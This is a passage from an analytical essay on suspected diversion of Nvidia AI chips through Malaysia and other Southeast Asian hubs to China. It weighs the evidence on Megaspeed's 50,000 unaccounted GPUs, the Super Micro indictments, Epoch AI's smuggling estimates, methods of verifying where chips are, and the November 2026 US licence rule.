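Megaspeed's links to China have received at least as much attention as its inventory. C4ADS traced its ownership and found ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. In *Nvidia* (2026), the blogger Rod Dubitsky relays a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore arm lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. On 8 December 2026, the New York Times reported, citing US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency.

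Links like these are weak evidence that servers left Malaysia, because a lawful business could have them too. A company set up to rent computing time to Chinese customers, which has generally been legal, would probably have Chinese founders and lenders. It would also have less need to smuggle, since its customers could use the chips remotely. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* also distinguishes renting from smuggling, describing data centers in Southeast Asia as a "legal gray area" and smuggling networks as illegal.

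The Alibaba loan, for example, is consistent with both ordinary lending and a secret purchase by the lender. A lender whose collateral is a Malaysian cloud business would normally want the servers to stay in Malaysia, because they are most of what it could seize. If the lender was secretly the buyer, it might want them moved.

Ownership does affect whether the original sales were legal. Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the chips go to Malaysia. If such a parent controlled Megaspeed, suppliers may have sent controlled goods to an unauthorised buyer even if every server stayed in Malaysia. This would be diversion, but it would not explain the missing 50,000.

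Evidence about places is more useful than an ownership chart because it can give inspectors a building to visit. In 2024 Megaspeed told investors in a Mandarin presentation that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner had been built in "a specific area". According to Crypto News Navigator, investigators later found that a Chinese company with the same branding was advertising jobs near a site in Shanghai, and that the jobs involved working on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The advertisements don't prove that the GPUs were in Shanghai, because engineers there can manage servers in Malaysia over the internet.

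Some coverage conflated these kinds of evidence. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that Alice Huang had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia GPUs. A Tom's Hardware headline turned that commitment into an allegation that Megaspeed had helped China get $2 billion worth of processors.

### From investigation to charges

The US investigation began in May 2024, more than a year before Bloomberg reported the gap. Officials asked for records on Megaspeed in late 2024 and for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In June 2025 they checked Megaspeed in person in Singapore with local police (CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026).

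The Commerce Department then stopped its part of the investigation, and accounts of why differ. According to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026), the New York Times reported that the work stopped suddenly after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to prosecutors. Both accounts could be true. The halt is weak evidence about where the chips were, but it may help explain why no official count has appeared.

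Singapore police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to CryptoRank. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* described this as an investigation into export control violations, which is different because Singapore does not enforce unilateral US controls. Malaysia's trade ministry said in late 2025 that it saw no clear evidence of violations and welcomed more information. By November 2026 the ministry had started its wider review of re-exported chips.

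That month, American officials confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six firms it regards as affiliates, in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to sell to them, which officials usually refuse (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The listing is an administrative decision based on suspected diversion, and no court had to test the evidence.

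The first charges followed on 8 December. Prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, of conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang to divert servers to China, including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The indictment expands the Super Micro case they brought in March.

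Shao allegedly financed the purchases, helped coordinate shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. According to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026), Liaw allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of the servers contained Blackwell chips.

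Liaw is awaiting trial, and the Justice Department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Another man charged in March, Ting-Wei Sun, signed a plea agreement in September. The indictment also describes a Megaspeed executive it calls "Owner-1", whose career matches Alice Huang's, but prosecutors have not charged her. They have not charged Megaspeed either, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

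These charges are much stronger evidence of diversion than the inventory gap, because prosecutors have text messages and describe particular orders. But they do not explain the gap. At eight GPUs each, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 GPUs, about a sixth of the missing number. Servers bought through a Japanese front company may also never have appeared in trade records under Megaspeed's name. In that case they are in neither the 136,000 GPUs imported nor the 86,000 counted, and Megaspeed could be guilty of diverting them even if all 50,000 missing GPUs were in a warehouse.

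### A range that starts at zero

In its April 2026 smuggling estimate, made before any of the charges that mention Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumed that between zero and 50,000 of the chips in the gap had gone to China. For the Super Micro case, it had an indictment to rely on and used a range that excluded zero, $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

This is a sensible way to treat an unexplained gap, because counting all 50,000 chips would mean treating missing paperwork as smuggling, and leaving Megaspeed out would mean assuming that Nvidia's explanation was correct.

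Readers can easily miss the zero because Epoch AI also publishes a list of allegations that adds up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The list includes all 50,000 Megaspeed chips, which count as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most are newer than the H100. Megaspeed makes up about 39% of the total. Epoch AI describes the chips in that total as "diverted or missing", so the total is not a count of chips known to have been smuggled.

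The choice has a large effect on the final estimate. Epoch AI reduces the alleged chip counts by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reports, then scales them up, assuming that only about a quarter of diversion is discovered. Each Megaspeed chip counted therefore adds roughly three chips to the estimate. Counting 50,000 Megaspeed chips instead of none would add about 355,000 H100-equivalents to the part of the model based on diversion cases, which has a median of 530,000. Epoch AI then blends this with a separate estimate based on resale in China, which reduces the effect.

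The December charges make it less likely that Megaspeed as a company diverted no chips, but they are little evidence of how many of these particular chips were diverted. They also create a risk of double counting. Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate, partly because reports named different suppliers. If the servers in the new indictment are among both the Super Micro shipments and Megaspeed's recorded imports, some chips are in the list twice.

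### The count that would settle it

The kind of balance used earlier for Malaysia also works for one company's GPUs:

imported = installed + stored + sold or returned + unaccounted for

Nvidia could narrow the gap immediately by publishing how many GPUs it found in the extra warehouses, and on what date.

A proper count would start with serial numbers from Nvidia and from every server maker that supplied Megaspeed or its affiliates. Inspectors would match these to the import declarations, then visit all the data centers and warehouses at about the same time, so that nobody could move machines between sites. They would have to open the servers and read the numbers on the GPUs themselves, because smugglers in other cases have removed the chips from servers after an inspection (Tom's Hardware). For any missing machine, Megaspeed would need to produce a repair receipt, or an invoice and a buyer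 who could show where the machine was.

If the inspectors found all 136,000, they would clear Megaspeed of diverting the hardware in this count, though not of the scheme in the indictment. Proving that a missing GPU was in China would take more evidence, such as finding its serial number on a machine in Shanghai.

The count is harder now than it would have been in 2025. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, and many of the servers have probably moved for that ordinary reason. Inspectors would need old delivery notes and data center access logs to work out where the machines were when Nvidia counted them.

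Some of those records may soon reach investigators. Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas about Megaspeed and Super Micro, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott has also asked Nvidia for all its records on Megaspeed, including the compliance reports, and given it until 10 December to confirm that it has told staff to gather them.

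## How to tell diversion from ordinary hub trade

A full count of serial numbers could settle the Megaspeed gap, but nobody can open every server that passes through Southeast Asia, so investigators need easier ways to decide which anomalies deserve that effort. They can learn very little from a stop in a hub. In *BIS Publishes New "Best Practices" for Industry to Guard Against Unlawful Diversion* (2011), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, called transshipment "a routine and growing part of legitimate world trade" but warned that it can also disguise where goods are going.

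### The cases side by side

| Case | Signal | Best lawful explanation | Evidence that tested it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Singapore revenue | $23.7 billion billed to a city-state in fiscal 2025 | Foreign companies' invoicing offices | Delivery figures and revenue by customer headquarters | Refuted |
| Malaysia's imports | $6.45 billion of computers from Taiwan in four months | New data centers | Power capacity added in 2025 | Explained in part |
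| Malaysia's server factories | More hardware imported than data centers had room for | Assembly for American buyers | Manufacturers' accounts and a material balance | Unresolved |
| Shipments labelled as restricted Nvidia GPUs | 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong worth $13.4 million | Accessories, repairs or wrong labels | Prices and quantities | Supported |
| South African gold | $78.2 billion missing from export records | Gold listed under another heading | The central bank's export figures | Refuted for about three quarters of the gap |
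| Chinese and Malaysian server records | $3.2 billion that only China recorded | Resale through Singapore, free zones, legal H20s | Freight, prices and Malaysia's exports to other countries | Supported, amount unresolved |
| Megaspeed's inventory | 50,000 GPUs imported but not counted | Storage and late arrivals | Nvidia's site visits | Unresolved |

"Refuted" means only that what people claimed about the figure was wrong. For example, the Singapore revenue did not represent chips arriving in Singapore, but prosecutors there have still charged five people over servers that did pass through. "Supported" means that diversion fits the evidence better than the lawful explanations do, but it is not proven.

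The size of an anomaly does not reliably indicate its cause. The Singapore revenue was almost 1,800 times as large as the labelled shipments, but the shipments are better evidence of diversion because a shipment record lists a sender, a recipient and a product, and few lawful causes fit all three. A company's or country's total combines many orders, and any of several lawful causes can change it.

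### What the claims lost on the way

The numbers mostly stayed the same when they were repeated, but their descriptions changed. Revenue billed to Singapore was described as chips in Singapore, computers shipped to Malaysia as GPUs, and a commitment to buy $2 billion of Nvidia hardware as $2 billion of processors for China. In each of these cases, readers could have found the missing caveat in the original source. Checking the source would not have helped with the gold figure, because the UN study that published it also called it smuggling.

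Innocent explanations also lost caveats when they were repeated. Super Micro's worldwide production capacity was presented as the capacity of one plant in Johor, and an estimate of data center space that probably included unfinished sites could easily be mistaken for space that was ready to use. Nvidia said it had found Megaspeed's missing hardware but gave no number, so anyone who cites that statement as an answer is assuming that the amount found matches the amount missing.

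The Super Micro case is being reported in a similar way. Prosecutors say $2.5 billion of servers went to a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1. According to Epoch AI, the indictment values the servers that reached China at only $510 million, though it also alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) and *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) both describe the case as a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China. That is a fair description of the alleged scheme, but readers will probably take $2.5 billion as the value of the servers that arrived.

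People who cite Isabel Juniewicz's analysis of Chinese and Malaysian records are more likely to keep its caveat, because she wrote in the title that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

### An order of checks

The checks in this table run roughly from easiest to hardest. The early ones use published figures and can show in an afternoon that an apparent anomaly isn't one. The later ones need records from a buyer or a warehouse, or access to the chips.

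| Check | Hub trade predicts | Diversion predicts |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure records | The anomaly shrinks when sales are listed by delivery or headquarters | The goods really did reach the hub |
| Pooled codes | Equal and opposite gaps under related codes, with matching weights | A gap that remains after pooling, unless the sender used a related code as cover |
| Material balance | A remainder that shrinks as stored goods go into use | A remainder that persists |
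| Installed capacity | Powered data halls, or dated plans for them | Imports that keep arriving with nowhere to run |
| Partner records | The missing goods turn up in a third country's records | China records arrivals that the hub never recorded sending |
| The buyer's means | An end user with premises, power and customers | An end user that could not run what it ordered |
| Physical or chip-level confirmation | Working chips with the right serial numbers at the declared site | Missing chips, dummies, or serial numbers that turn up in China |

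Someone with a tip about a particular warehouse should skip this sequence and go straight to the warehouse. The Singapore fraud investigation began with a tip.

Passing an early check does not rule out diversion. If two related codes balance, the goods crossed the border, but a sender may still have declared servers as components to hide them. Malaysia's material balance and its data center capacity both gave ranges too wide to settle whether servers were diverted in 2025. Repeating both estimates would make them more useful. Lawfully stored servers should be installed as data halls open, so the number unaccounted for should fall within a few quarters, whereas diverted servers will never appear there.

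**The buyer's means.** The first check on a particular company is whether the declared end user has the means to use the chips. It is easy to check the wrong company, because many buyers in hub trade never use the goods. An invoicing office in Singapore cannot run GPUs, and neither can most distributors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 guidance lists eleven red flags. They include commercial quantities ordered to a residential address and companies with hardly any online presence, according to WorldECR (2025). None of them proves diversion. The bureau tells exporters to inquire when they see one, and lets them go ahead if it "can be explained or justified". An exporter who sells without an explanation risks knowingly breaking the law.

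The lack of a data center is much stronger evidence of diversion than having one is of legitimate trade. A company with no data center and no prospect of one has little lawful use for 10,000 GPUs. But a company with a real data center can fill it and send the next delivery to Shenzhen, so Megaspeed's working servers are little evidence of what happened to the missing ones.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of checking where chips are, who has them and what they are used for. It rates paperwork checks low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind other companies. It rates on-site inspections high, but they are expensive, and inspectors can only tell that a chip is missing if they have a list of what should be there. General US record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs.

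Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already sent to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking at the stickers for signs of tampering.

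Inspectors often need to check only a sample of the servers at a site. If a tenth of the servers are missing or fake, a random sample of 30 from the inventory has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred is missing or fake, inspectors need to check about 300 to have nearly the same chance. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, because an owner hiding diversion would choose only servers that are present and genuine.

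Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send back particular chips at short notice. Nobody uses this method to enforce export controls yet. An owner would find it hard to return a chip that is in Shenzhen, but lawful owners would have to interrupt their chips' work to comply.

A trusted server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip in Johor can reply almost at once. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the server, but the chip must sign the reply cryptographically to prove that it sent it.

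A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because congestion or a roundabout cable route can delay the reply from a chip that has never left Johor. An inspector who treated every slow reply as diversion would create a new kind of false positive. Boxed chips do not reply at all. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing, and the lawful explanation for Megaspeed's missing GPUs is that they were at those stages.

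In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Cotton's office (2025) called Malaysia a high-risk transshipment point and proposed testing anti-diversion features on chips shipped there. It also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with these features. Faster clearance would give lawful traders a reason to volunteer the evidence that hub trade usually lacks.

### What exposed the known cases

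Cases where the answer is already fairly clear can serve as controls for judging trade totals. In the gold dispute, the totals gave a false alarm when the trade was innocent. The Super Micro and Gigabyte cases show how the totals perform when diversion probably did occur.

Part of the Super Micro case now rests on a guilty plea. The contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states.

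Checking the buyer's capacity would have raised the alarm. Prosecutors say that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that they contained about 80,000 chips, which would need around 144 megawatts at 1.8 kilowatts each. Asking for the electricity contract could have helped a seller judge whether Company-1 could run them. US officials put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

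Trade totals would have been weak evidence of diversion at best. If Company-1 is the Bangkok company OBON, as reports suggest, the alleged scheme may account for much of Thailand's unusually large share of Super Micro's shipments. But a data center boom would look the same in trade data, and Thailand is having one. It approved a $24.8 billion project for ByteDance's TikTok this year, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

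The posts and articles about Malaysia's surge relied on Taiwan's export statistics, which may have missed the servers altogether. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the servers as assembled in the United States.

The Gigabyte case began when Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to secure loans. Bloomberg then reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips had been installed at a Shanghai data center, and identified it by serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai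 was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte does not know how the server reached China. It has not named the customer and declined to say whether it was Megaspeed.

The match proves that the serial numbers are genuine. It doesn't quite prove that the machine is in Shanghai, because a dishonest borrower could list collateral it does not have. But diversion is a much better explanation, since a borrower committing that fraud would have needed the serial number of a particular machine in Malaysia.

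For Blackwell chips sold in late 2025, timing also rules out the lawful explanation that resellers bought them before the rules tightened. Older cases left that possibility open. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese entities had obtained restricted chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro, but could not tell whether the resellers had bought them before the change.

This machine would have been too small to notice in any trade total. Its 72 GPUs would cost $3.2 million at about $45,000 each, the price of Megaspeed's GB300s. That is less than 0.1% of Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in October 2025. Even the whole $270 million would have been less than 8% of that month's exports.

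Other cases also came to light through evidence specific to each. Gerut reports that three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in the name of phony buyers in Thailand, and that a company's compliance staff stopped the order. A stopped order doesn't appear in customs data. Prosecutors in Florida say a fake realty company was the front for shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. That company would have failed any check of whether it could afford the goods. WireScreen found a Chinese reseller on Telegram advertising 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, supposedly located in Malaysia, to Russian buyers. An advertisement is weaker evidence than a guilty plea or a serial number, because the seller may not have the goods.

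Smugglers lie to customs officers and suppliers. Much of the useful evidence in these cases came instead from their dealings with lenders, customers and each other, where they have less reason to lie.

### How strong a signal has to be

How convincing a signal is also depends on the base rate. In this invented example, companies place 1,000 orders for AI servers in a year, and smugglers divert 50 of them, or 5%. An inspector looks for end users with no room for what they ordered. This is true of 60% of the diverted orders and 3% of the lawful ones, where the reason is mostly that construction is behind schedule.

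The inspector flags 30 diverted orders and about 28 lawful ones. A flagged order therefore has a 51% chance of being diverted, even though the signal is 20 times as common among diverted orders as among lawful ones. That factor of 20 is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, works most simply with odds:

odds of diversion after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

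Here the odds of diversion rise from 1:19 to 20:19. The next table varies both inputs. A surge in imports appears in 80% of diverted orders and 40% of lawful ones, which gives a ratio of 2. A serial number appears in Chinese records for 10% of diverted orders and, through clerical errors, for 0.01% of lawful ones, which gives a ratio of 1,000.

| Base rate | After an import surge (2) | After finding no capacity (20) | After a serial number in China (1,000) |
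|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% | 91% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% | 98% |
| 20% | 33% | 83% | 99.6% |

If the base rate of diversion is 1%, five out of six buyers who fail the capacity check are innocent. If it is 20%, five out of six are diverting the goods. Two people can therefore agree on everything about a buyer and still reasonably disagree about its guilt, because they differ on how common diversion is among such buyers. An import surge is weak evidence at either base rate, but tracing one of the buyer's chips to China by its serial number largely settles the question.

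Passing the capacity check is also only weak evidence that a buyer is legitimate. The check misses 20 of the 50 diverted orders, so a buyer who passes still has about a 2% chance of being a smuggler, down from 5%.

People are most likely to go wrong when they combine signals. Suppose inspectors also fail to find the servers at the buyer's site, and this signal also has a ratio of 20. Multiplying the two ratios gives 400, which implies a 95% chance of diversion. But a construction delay could cause both signals, because a buyer whose data hall isn't finished would keep its servers boxed up elsewhere. If the two signals always occur together, the second adds no information and the chance of diversion stays at 51%. Treating Megaspeed's power shortage and its missing GPUs as independent evidence would risk this mistake.

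For a whole country, the important questions are how much of the trade is diverted and which orders are involved. Some AI chips have almost certainly gone from Malaysia to China, so we no longer need a statistical test to tell whether Malaysian trade includes diversion.

### Why a national total cannot pick out a guilty flow

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) is the obvious starting point for a base rate. It combines evidence from diversion cases with evidence of resale in China.

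The diversion half depends on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 240,000 H100-equivalents in the known allegations really went to China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 300,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.4 million.

The resale half of the model multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. The assumed range for 2024 is 38 to 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The model then scales the result up, because about 18% of smuggled chips may never pass through a vendor.

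Two other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. In April 2025, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk projected a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for that year. The similarity is only limited confirmation, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI's resale model is partly based on the same work.

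A total of 660,000 chips is a reason to take every plausible route seriously, but none of this shows which routes they took. Most could have passed through Malaysia, or through Thailand, or through a larger number of small routes that nobody has described.

The smuggling total already includes Megaspeed's GPUs, so citing its size as evidence that those GPUs were probably smuggled would also be circular.

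### Both kinds of error in the November 2026 rule

Officials often have to act before they know which orders are being diverted. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If letting a diverted order through does nine times as much harm as blocking a lawful one, it makes sense to block any order with more than a 10% chance of diversion. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. Requiring a licence harms a lawful buyer less than a ban does, so weaker evidence can justify it, provided that officials answer applications quickly.

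The US licence rule for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil came into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the same reason for all five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", in its summary and calls that risk "unacceptable" in its background section. The first phrase is a claim about the base rate of diversion, and "unacceptable" adds a judgement about how much risk to tolerate, but neither is an allegation that any particular buyer has diverted chips.

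The rule exempts chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter reports the transactions. The exemption covers a large part of the hub trade, including chips for American cloud companies' own data centers in Johor. It also gives smugglers a new reason to name an American company as the end user.

The other half of the rule restricts remote use. Since 2009, the bureau had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Chinese demand for remote computing is still one of the best lawful explanations for Southeast Asia's imports in 2025, but it will be a much weaker one for imports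 after November 2026. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster warns in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule makes contestable assertions about the legality of some earlier arrangements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write its remote access rule itself. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

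Lawful buyers were affected within days. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had told partners including Dell and Super Micro it would temporarily stop server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If the pause covers every customer, it also delays shipments to the American companies that the rule exempts. Yicai also reports that lenders delayed a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients.

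Taiwan sent Malaysia about $22 billion of computers in 2024 and 2025. Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records was smuggling and all of it came from Taiwan, a complete halt to the trade in those years would have blocked roughly six dollars of other goods for every dollar of smuggled ones. Licensing can block less legitimate trade if officials can tell the orders apart by checking the buyer's means and carrying out inspections.

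Missing real diversion also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. The Gigabyte customer had to give written assurances, as all the company's customers do, but the machine apparently went to Shanghai anyway. A licence application at least gives officials a chance to ask about the end user before the goods leave. The limits on remote use may also increase smuggling, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia have more reason to buy them on the black market.

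The rule will make later trade figures harder to interpret. Malaysia's trade was already at a record in October 2026, the last full month before the rule. According to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Sets Record RM41.8 Billion Trade Surplus Amid U.S. Chip Risks* (2026), trade with Taiwan rose by 166.6% from a year earlier to 54.7 billion ringgit, and exports to Taiwan rose by 292.6% to 31.8 billion. That leaves 22.9 billion ringgit of imports from Taiwan, about 84% more than a year earlier. Some buyers may have brought purchases forward, since the industry expected a rule of this kind, but they had only three days between seeing the text and having to comply.

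A general pause stops legitimate orders as well as those meant for diversion, so a fall in imports in December and January would not show that the missing goods had been bound for China. The fall may be delayed because the rule gives some goods already in transit 30 days to arrive. Once licences are granted, several months of orders could arrive together and look like a new surge.

Servers may also start going to Vietnam or India instead. Lawful operators could be building there because they need no licence, but smugglers could be moving there for the same reason. The wait for new hardware also makes a repeat of the capacity calculation unreliable, since data halls that stand empty in 2027 may be waiting for licences.

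Re-exports from Malaysia may be the easiest figure to misread. Data centers that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Some may instead sell their machines or move them to another country. A jump in Malaysian server exports that February could therefore equally come from operators complying with the rule, even if it looks like smugglers selling off their stock.
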